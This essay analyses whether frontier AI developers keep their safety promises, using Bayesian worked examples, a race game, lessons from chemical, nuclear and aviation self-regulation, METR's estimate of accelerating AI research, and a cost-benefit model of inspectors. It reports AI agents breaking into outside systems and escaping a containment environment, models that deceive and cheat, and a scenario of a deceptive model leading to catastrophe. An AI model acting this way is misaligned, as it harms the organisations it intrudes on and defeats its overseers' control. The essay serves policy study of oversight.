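The chance that a reliable company keeps two particular promises and breaks the other three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.5%. For an unreliable company it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 3.1%. There are ten ways to pick which two promises Hartwell kept, but this multiplies both figures by ten, so it doesn't affect the result. Since you started at even odds, the chance that Hartwell is reliable is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 3.1), or about 14%.

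Suppose you hear about promises from the news, which reports every broken promise but only half of the kept ones. This is realistic, because a system card that comes out on time isn't newsworthy. If a reliable company keeps 80 out of 100 promises, you hear about 40 kept and 20 broken, so two-thirds of the promises you hear about are kept. If an unreliable company keeps 30 out of 100, you hear about 15 kept and 70 broken, so only about 18% of those you hear about are kept.

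With these new rates, a reliable company has about a 1.65% chance of producing Hartwell's record, and an unreliable one has about a 1.74% chance. The chance that Hartwell is reliable is therefore 1.65 / (1.65 + 1.74), or about 49%. With reporting this selective, two kept promises out of five are almost no evidence about Hartwell's reliability, though they looked damning at first.

The bias can also go the other way, if a company announces its successes and keeps quiet about its failures.

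| How you came to hear of two kept promises and three broken ones | Chance that Hartwell is reliable | Chance that it keeps its next costly promise |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and broken promises are equally easy to notice | 14% | 37% |
| People notice kept promises half as often | 49% | 54% |
| People notice broken promises half as often | 3% | 32% |

The last column combines the two kinds of company. In the top row, for example, it is 14% of 80% plus 86% of 30%.

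In the record of AI developers, the two biases affect different promises. When a developer fails to publish something it promised, anyone can see that it is missing and critics will say so, while few people remark on a document that appears on time. Failures inside the company are much easier to miss. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed that Claude had broken into their systems, and outsiders rarely learn when management overrules a safety team. So we should probably think a little better of developers' record on publishing documents than the headlines suggest, and be less confident about their conduct in private.

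A critic's list of a company's failings can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how often the company fails. The best remedy is to list the company's promises before checking whether it kept them. Wang and colleagues did this when they checked 16 companies against the same 30 indicators, but most of those promises were easy to keep. Nobody has published a similar list of promises that are hard to keep.

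The result for a company with a short record can also depend heavily on how we classify a single ambiguous case, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power. If we decide that one of Hartwell's three broken promises was really kept, the chance that Hartwell is reliable rises from 14% to 61%. The calculation treats the promises as independent, but if a company broke three promises because of one funding crisis, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

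### What could make developers better or worse

Even a correct estimate of a company's reliability holds only if its circumstances stay much the same, and they won't. Suppose stronger competition halves the rate at which both kinds of company keep costly promises. Hartwell's chance of keeping its next one then falls from 54% to 27%, even on the more generous reading of its record. In this example, the change in circumstances affects the estimate more than the dispute about selective reporting does.

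Some changes should improve conduct. Developers now face embedded evaluators, a state law that penalises them for breaking their own frameworks, and a lawsuit from California's attorney general. Frightening incidents also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries accepted rigorous outside oversight only after a disaster. The United States began requiring drug companies to get approval before selling a medicine only after a toxic sulfanilamide product killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Its leaders asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought fear of flying would limit the industry's growth.

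Fear can fade quickly, though. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Early the next month, Sam Altman called for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Mandatory rules can be light, so he did not strictly contradict OpenAI's request, but the emphasis had changed within weeks.

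Liability gives a company good reason to avoid harm that it could afford to pay for, but a company that would go bankrupt after a large disaster has no further financial reason to avoid an even larger one. The nuclear industry has this problem too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that US law caps what nuclear operators owe after a radiation accident at the amount of insurance available to the industry.

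Other changes are likely to make conduct worse. Developers owe far more money than when they made their early promises, so a long pause would be harder to afford. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the money it had then committed to computing infrastructure. Faster releases also leave less time for tests, including the laboratory trials that Anthropic already finds too slow.

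### The race argument

Developers say they weakened their promises because they are in a race. Suppose a developer, Hartwell, has one rival, Marlow, and each must decide whether to slow down for safety. The numbers rate how good each result is for Hartwell, and Marlow's position is the same with the roles reversed.

| | Marlow slows down | Marlow races |
|---|---|---|
| Hartwell slows down | 3 | 0 |
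| Hartwell races | 4 | 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (3 each) than race together (1 each). But if Marlow slows down, Hartwell does better by racing (4 instead of 3), and if Marlow races, Hartwell still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). Marlow reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 instead of 3, even if neither company is greedy or dishonest.

The result depends on racing alone being worth 4. Suppose Hartwell's leaders value it at only 2 because they believe it could cause a disaster that would ruin them too. Slowing down is then Hartwell's best choice as long as it thinks Marlow is more likely than not to do the same, and the companies mainly need a way to check on each other. If racing alone is worth 4, checking is not enough, because each company would want to cheat even if it trusted the other, and only a penalty would stop it.

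Public statements don't show which situation the developers are in, because a company that planned to cheat would also praise cooperation. Support for penalties that would apply to the company itself, like those in Amodei's proposed law, is better evidence. Additional competitors make any agreement harder, and Mowshowitz suggested in October that new models from Google and Meta might complicate efforts to slow down.

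The race argument explains some of the record well. As it predicts, developers have generally accepted short delays, which put little of their lead at risk, but refused to promise long ones. It is a poor excuse for much of the rest, because a company can keep many promises without losing ground in the race. OpenAI would not have fallen behind by telling the Australian government sooner about the Medicare portal, and xAI could have published a system card for Grok 4 without delaying its next model. Failures like these are better evidence of a company's character because competition explains little of them.

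### Three other industries

Other industries have also promised to regulate themselves when the public feared them. Their history doesn't provide a reliable base rate, because the best-known cases are the ones that went unusually well or badly. It is more useful for finding out which conditions made self-regulation succeed or fail.

The best data come from the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that all its members had to adopt. The codes contained over 100 practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the association expelled none of them for falling short.

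King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. Federal law required factories to report their toxic releases, which let them follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry, and measured how quickly members and non-members improved.

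Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen pollution fall and might have credited the programme.

The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this method had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. The researchers therefore advised caution about the claim that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped. They attributed the results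 to some companies joining for the good name and then making little effort because nobody checked.

King's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that the industry later strengthened the programme with outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and that newer research suggests these changes helped. In 2002, 18 years after Bhopal, when the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* covered the criticism, the industry could cite outside verification of a new security programme.

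American nuclear operators are the best-known success. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because they believed that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. This idea gave Rees the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the institute. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other operators, then gives the plant a numerical grade. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed annual meeting at which chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst.

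INPO can do more than embarrass its members. According to a presentation published by CSIS, poor grades affect a plant's insurance, and INPO can take a problem to the company's board. When some members resisted during its first five years, the industry gave it more authority. INPO has also twice shown its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which shut down a plant in one of those cases, according to King and Lenox. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

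Nuclear plants became much more dependable. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's then head, James Ellis, said a typical reactor had gone from producing 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to about 91%, and from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. The improvements were also profitable, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Nuclear operators therefore often made money by keeping their safety promises, which is much less true of a developer that holds back a finished model.

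Boeing's 737 MAX shows that having a regulator is not enough to ensure safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the aircraft's certification work on its behalf. Boeing, hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model, added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and told the FAA and pilots too little about the software. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

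A US House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes reported in 2020 that 39% of the employees doing certification work for the FAA who responded to an internal Boeing survey had felt undue pressure. Boeing paid the employees who had the expertise to find the problem, and the FAA, which had the power to stop the aircraft, depended on Boeing for information. Delegation does not always fail, since flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, but it failed here when the manufacturer was racing a competitor. The crashes then cost Boeing many billions of dollars, so we can't assume that a company will avoid a disaster merely because it would be bad for business.

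### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

King and Lenox suspect that INPO worked because it had few members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that cheated. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". These outsiders need enough independence to judge fairly and enough knowledge to judge well, and at Boeing nobody had both. King later added that successful programmes have impartial checks and a way to change the rules.

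| Condition | US nuclear operators (INPO) | Chemical companies (Responsible Care in the 1990s) | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes, through reputation | Partly |
| Every important company takes part | Yes | Most large ones did | Not in any single scheme |
| Competition between members is weak | Yes | No | No |
| Independent, well-informed inspectors | Yes | No | At a few companies, with limits |
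| Penalties that hurt | Yes | None used | Few |
| A regulator ready to step in | Yes | Not to enforce the codes | No settled arrangement |
| Outsiders can measure results | Yes | Yes, because of a reporting law | Mostly not |

AI developers look more like the chemical companies of the 1990s than like nuclear operators. Their safety frameworks resemble the Responsible Care codes, since each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own progress. But AI developers' conduct is harder to check. King and Lenox could expose the chemical industry's failure because the law required every large factory to report its emissions in the same way. Nobody could do the same study of AI developers today, because they don't have to publish comparable figures on how often their models escape control or how many safety warnings management rejects.

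*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers share a reputation, much as nuclear operators do. This is probably true of a catastrophe, after which governments might restrict them all. It is less true of smaller accidents. A nuclear operator usually gained nothing when a plant in another state shut down. But customers who lose confidence in one AI company can switch to another the same day, so a developer may benefit from a rival's accident.

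*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes creating a shared interest deliberately, through an insurer that the developers own together. The insurer would enforce standards and review incidents. Each company would have its own money at risk when another was careless, so it would have a reason to complain before an accident happened.

Participation is uneven, and even INPO now has trouble with newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine start-ups in a federal reactor programme belongs to INPO's scheme for suppliers. New AI companies appear all the time, and even the established ones sign different promises. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to some independent testing and to shutting systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of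 Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the call.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to fill some of these gaps with a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for tests and incident reports and would certify auditors. Its model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. The AI companies' version would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers are undecided. The companies initially wanted federal oversight, so they are not solely to blame for its absence, but without it the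 authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective.

The White House Accord may prove somewhat stronger than its voluntary status suggests. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates make the promises easy to check. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. It also welcomes the companies' freedom to pick their own auditors. Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) objects that auditors chosen this way have a conflict of interest, and Boeing's experience supports that objection.

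David Robinson's advice to hire people from nuclear power and aviation would help developers prevent accidents, but it would not supply the missing conditions, most clearly penalties and protection from competition, which developers can't easily create on their own. Expertise alone was not enough at Boeing, which had plenty of aviation experts. Claims Journal (2010) reported that when a US commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the commission's co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

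### Changing one's mind

Defenders of the developers object that a broken promise may show only that the company learned something. AI has changed greatly since 2023, and a leader who kept a bad policy just to be consistent would be more dangerous than one who changed it. Punishing every revision also rewards companies that never promised anything. It is fair to ask critics who call a company untrustworthy what standard they are applying and whether any of its rivals meets it.

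This objection is right about revision in general, so we need ways to tell an honest revision from an opportunistic one. The most useful question is whether the reason for the change was new. Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping its promise to pause. One was that tests for dangerous abilities were so hard to interpret, which it learned only by experience. The other was that rivals might be careless, but Anthropic already knew this in 2023 and had written that it would be no excuse.

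The direction of a company's revisions also matters. If its leaders are following the evidence, some of their changes should place greater burdens on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both pass this test to some extent, since each now supports stricter laws than it once did. A company that only ever found reasons to loosen the rules would deserve much less trust.

When a company drops a promise just before it would have to keep it, the timing is weaker evidence of opportunism than it seems. People often study a commitment seriously only when it is about to take effect, so honest leaders may discover its flaws at that point. The company's replacement for the promise is better evidence. For example, if a promise to pause turns out to rest on bad tests, dropping the pause does not fix them, so it matters whether the company also develops better tests.

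Developers could make their record easier to judge by writing down, with each promise, what discovery would justify abandoning it. If they later abandoned a promise, they could show an outside evaluator the evidence of that discovery.

Even a correct judgement of a company's motives may not help much in predicting its conduct. If honest leaders will drop a promise whenever competition becomes intense, their promise is little more reliable than an insincere one.

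## Does the case for concern depend on how fast AI will advance?

If honest leaders drop a promise when competition becomes intense, the harm depends on what their models can do by then. Courts, customers and legislatures can correct a failing company if they have several years. If AI advances very fast, they may not have that long.

### Four views of the danger

*AI 2027* (2025) describes a leading company whose AI speeds up its research until the models design their own successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario with colleagues. In it, the company finds evidence that its best model is deceiving it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese rival is close behind. The scenario has one ending for each decision, and in one of them AI kills nearly everybody. On this view, weak institutions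 are an emergency because nobody would have time to reverse a bad decision. The argument assumes that the speed-up will keep compounding and that the resulting systems will be hard to control, and people dispute both assumptions.

Former staff of the companies do not all share this view. Jacob Coxon called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. David Robinson is not especially worried about extinction, although Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that getting models to act as people intend is an unsolved scientific problem. Robinson's criticism of OpenAI depends much less on forecasts, because he thinks the models are already far more dangerous than those of six months earlier.

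Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and customers then have to reorganise their work around those products. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow this down further. Even rapid progress in the laboratory would reach most of society slowly. They oppose drastic limits on who may build AI and prefer measures that help society notice harm and recover from it, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. On this view, ordinary accountability is the way to deal with a developer that breaks its promises.

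The break-ins of 2026 count against this view. No customer had adopted the experimental model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security practice would have prevented the damage. That reply largely holds for Anthropic's badly configured tests, but it is less convincing for OpenAI's agents, which broke out of an environment meant to contain them.

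A third group objects to the talk of future danger itself. Gary Marcus calls it "pre-IPO marketing", but that motive only partly fits the companies' conduct towards regulation, and warnings used as marketing can still be true. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues in Daily Sabah that the real danger is already "in the present", in lost jobs, wider surveillance and concentrated power. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from military AI systems that already kill people (Los Angeles Times).

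Whittaker and Shoker have a stronger case than Marcus, because legislators have limited time and may spend it on the wrong problem. But the two kinds of harm often depend on the same decisions by the same companies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If Whittaker and Shoker are right, we don't need any forecast to have reason to worry about how reliable developers are.

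Dario Amodei thinks developers can manage the risk if they slow down. In his September essay, he writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers could now make good use of extra time. He believes that even a year or two more before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He rejects stopping altogether, though he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely (WPXI).

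This plan works only if developers spend the extra time on safety and their rivals slow down too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him saying that the only way to get widespread compliance "is to enshrine it in law". His position therefore depends on reliable institutions almost as much as Kokotajlo's does.

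### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

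The measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4 times. METR considered that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks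 less than its rivals do. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks and so gets higher scores than an independent tester would find.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two more of METR's own reservations. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. All of METR's estimates are above 1, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic has sped up, but much less certain that it has doubled its pace.

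METR roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that guess is right and the pace has exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In August Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). By September it had still not reported a sustained doubling of research speed attributable to AI. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and at 1.7 times in its card for Haiku 5.5.

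### What forecasters make of it

A doubling of speed is alarming mainly if it leads to further doublings. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the work and is not confident in that finding.

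There are reasons to doubt the extrapolation. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. But researchers who set up experiments faster may still have to wait for computing power to run them, and they still have to decide which results matter. An earlier acceleration also seems to have come from a new technique rather than from AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers started to build models that reason step by step.

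METR's Megan Kinniment said in IEEE Spectrum that progress could accelerate enough to make AI harder to control and still run into limits such as hardware and robotics. This possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because even a sustained doubling of the pace would halve the time that safety researchers and legislators have before each new level of capability.

Forecasters disagree by decades. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, which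 means nearly the same thing, the date moved to 2116. The change in wording shifted the forecast by 69 years.

That survey is now old, and more recent forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is a reason to take the possibility of fast progress more seriously, but one surprise at one company does not show that the shortest forecasts are right.

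People can also agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about what happens next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a small survey that separated these questions. It asked 8 experts and 10 people with excellent forecasting records to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, then estimate the chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed. The separation is useful because predictions about capabilities can be tested against Anthropic's next few models, long before anyone can settle what those capabilities would lead to.

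### Can we trust evidence that developers supply?

Much of this evidence comes from the companies whose reliability is in question. Mowshowitz writes that, judging only by the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe, but outsiders can't test them.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument, especially if one thinks fast progress is dangerous, but it leaves the public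 relying on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators who read the full assessment in confidence could check METR's reasoning without giving the roadmap to Anthropic's rivals.

Investors like fast progress, so Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate its speed. METR's findings appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, although McCandlish says the work began earlier in the year. In June Anthropic had claimed that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's figures were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public. However, Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* cautioned that the amount of code overstates the real gain.

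Employees' impressions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything.

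But Anthropic also has a reason to understate its speed. Its remaining promises to delay a model depend partly on whether automated research has doubled the pace of progress, so the difference between 1.9 and 2 may affect what it has to do. In August it publicly described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

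METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the same section of the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic was warning in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she thought it had already done so. Anthropic's models had improved since August, so this warning does not contradict the public version from that month. But the August version left out a doubt that readers needed, which made the situation look safer.

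Distrust of developers is a reason to be less certain about how fast AI is progressing and to give more weight to measurements that the companies do not control, but it is a poor reason to assume that progress is slow.

### When is oversight worth its cost?

A simple model shows how much the disagreement about speed matters. Suppose a government is deciding whether to put inspectors inside Hartwell, the invented developer. The inspectors are worth their cost, C, if

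q × r × [p × L + (1 − p) × l] > C

Here q is the chance that Hartwell fails in a way that does serious harm, r is the share of the loss that inspectors would prevent, and p is the chance of fast progress. If Hartwell fails, the loss is L under fast progress and l under slow progress. The part in square brackets is the average loss from a failure, given our uncertainty about speed. Multiplying it by q and r gives the loss that inspectors can be expected to prevent.

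Let L be $100 billion, l $10 billion, r 40% and C $1 billion. These figures and the values of q in the table are invented.

| Chance that Hartwell fails (q) | Loss prevented if progress is certainly slow | Loss prevented if progress is certainly fast | Chance of fast progress needed to justify inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $20 billion | None |
| 10% | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | Above 1 in 6 |
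| 5% | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | Above 44% |
| 2% | $0.08 billion | $0.8 billion | No chance is high enough |

If q, the chance that Hartwell fails, is 50%, the inspectors are worth their cost even if progress is certain to be slow. If q is 10%, they are worth it only if the chance of fast progress is above one in six. With these figures, people who expect rapid progress and people who doubt it should agree to have inspectors when q is above 25% and to do without them when q is below 2.5%. Between those values, the decision depends on how likely fast progress is.

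They may still disagree about how much oversight to fund. Suppose q is 50%, and a stricter regime would prevent 60% of the loss instead of 40% but cost $5 billion instead of $1 billion. The extra $4 billion is worth spending only if the chance of fast progress is above one in three. Two people who agree that Hartwell is unreliable and needs inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether the chance is that high, and so about the stricter regime.

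The share of its promises that a company breaks doesn't measure its q, because a broken promise such as a late system card rarely causes billions of dollars of damage. q is hard to estimate from a short and selectively reported record, so people who argue about the speed of AI progress are often really disagreeing about q.

### Changing the assumptions

The formula treats Hartwell's reliability and the speed of progress as unrelated, but fast progress probably makes failures more likely. Ignoring this connection understates the value of oversight. Suppose Hartwell has a 30% chance of failing under fast progress and 5% under slow progress, and there is a 20% chance that progress is fast. Its average chance of failure is 10%. If we put 10% into the formula, the inspectors prevent $1.12 billion of losses, barely more than they cost. If we instead use the separate chances for fast and slow progress,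 the figure is $2.56 billion, because failures are concentrated where they do the most harm.

Inspectors may also be bad at their job. If they prevented only 10% of the loss, hiring them would be justified only if the chance of fast progress were above one in nine, even at a company with a 50% chance of failing. Hiring more inspectors would not help much if Hartwell could hide its records from them, so r depends heavily on their access to those records.

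Oversight can do harm too. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, whose criticism Freedom Bunker reports, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. The enforced suspension of Claude Fable 5 lends this objection some support. Slowing AI could also delay medical benefits, a harm that Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure, takes seriously. If such harms raised the expected cost of inspectors from $1 billion to $3 billion, inspectors would be justified at a company with a 50% chance of failing only if the chance of fast progress were above about 6%.

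People disagree most about L. Kokotajlo would put it far above $100 billion, because he thinks human survival is at stake. If L were $10 trillion and q were 10%, a 0.15% chance of fast progress would be enough. With L that large, the result depends almost entirely on L, and the same reasoning could justify very harmful policies as easily as good ones if they promised to reduce the risk slightly. It is safer to look for oversight that is worth having even if L is modest.

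Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to adapt, which brings L much closer to l. If L and l were both $10 billion, inspectors at a company with a 10% chance of failing would never be worth $1 billion. Whittaker's argument changes l instead. If present harms are three times as large as in the example, the inspectors prevent $1.2 billion of losses even without fast progress. Amodei hopes that slowing down would reduce q, because developers would have more time to find faults before building the next model.

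### Policies for fast and slow progress

Some policies are worth having whichever forecast is right, because they impose little burden or because they have little effect until models become much more capable.

| Policy | Benefit if progress is slow | Benefit if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for reporting serious incidents | Victims can change passwords and check their records | Governments hear of a fault before a stronger model repeats it |
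| Protection for employees who report danger | Ordinary misconduct is harder to hide | Somebody can warn of problems with unreleased models |
| Outside evaluators with access to internal models | Customers and investors can rely on companies' claims | Officials learn early that research is accelerating |
| Better protection of model weights | Companies keep their trade secrets | Criminals and hostile governments can't easily steal dangerous models |

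Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Kokotajlo would regard all four measures as far too little, but the measures would give legislators better evidence for deciding whether to do more.

The timing of tests and risk reports should depend on gains in capability as well as the calendar. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old pace, a risk report every three to six months covers as much progress as the company used to make in six to twelve. Its 2023 policy avoided this problem by tying tests to increases in effective compute as well as to dates. A rule like this adds much testing only when a developer is improving quickly.

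Amodei's proposed waiting period has the same advantage, since it applies only when a company has built a much more capable model. The rule would cause little delay if such models were rare, and if they arrived several times a year, it would give people some time to study each one before it helped to build the next. Frequent waits could seriously reduce the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. But companies could still sell a new model during the wait, so they would lose research time but not revenue from that model.

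The case for stronger measures depends much more on the forecast. A complete ban on more capable models would be very expensive if progress were slow and the danger modest. Relying only on lawsuits after harm occurs is reasonable if each generation of models takes years to arrive. But if Anthropic keeps up the pace METR estimates, the company might replace a model several times before a court finishes hearing evidence about it. Legislators could prepare for this by giving an agency power to halt training only when a model crosses a published threshold, and by letting developers appeal quickly to a court. They could pass such a law without first agreeing on whether or when any model will cross that threshold.
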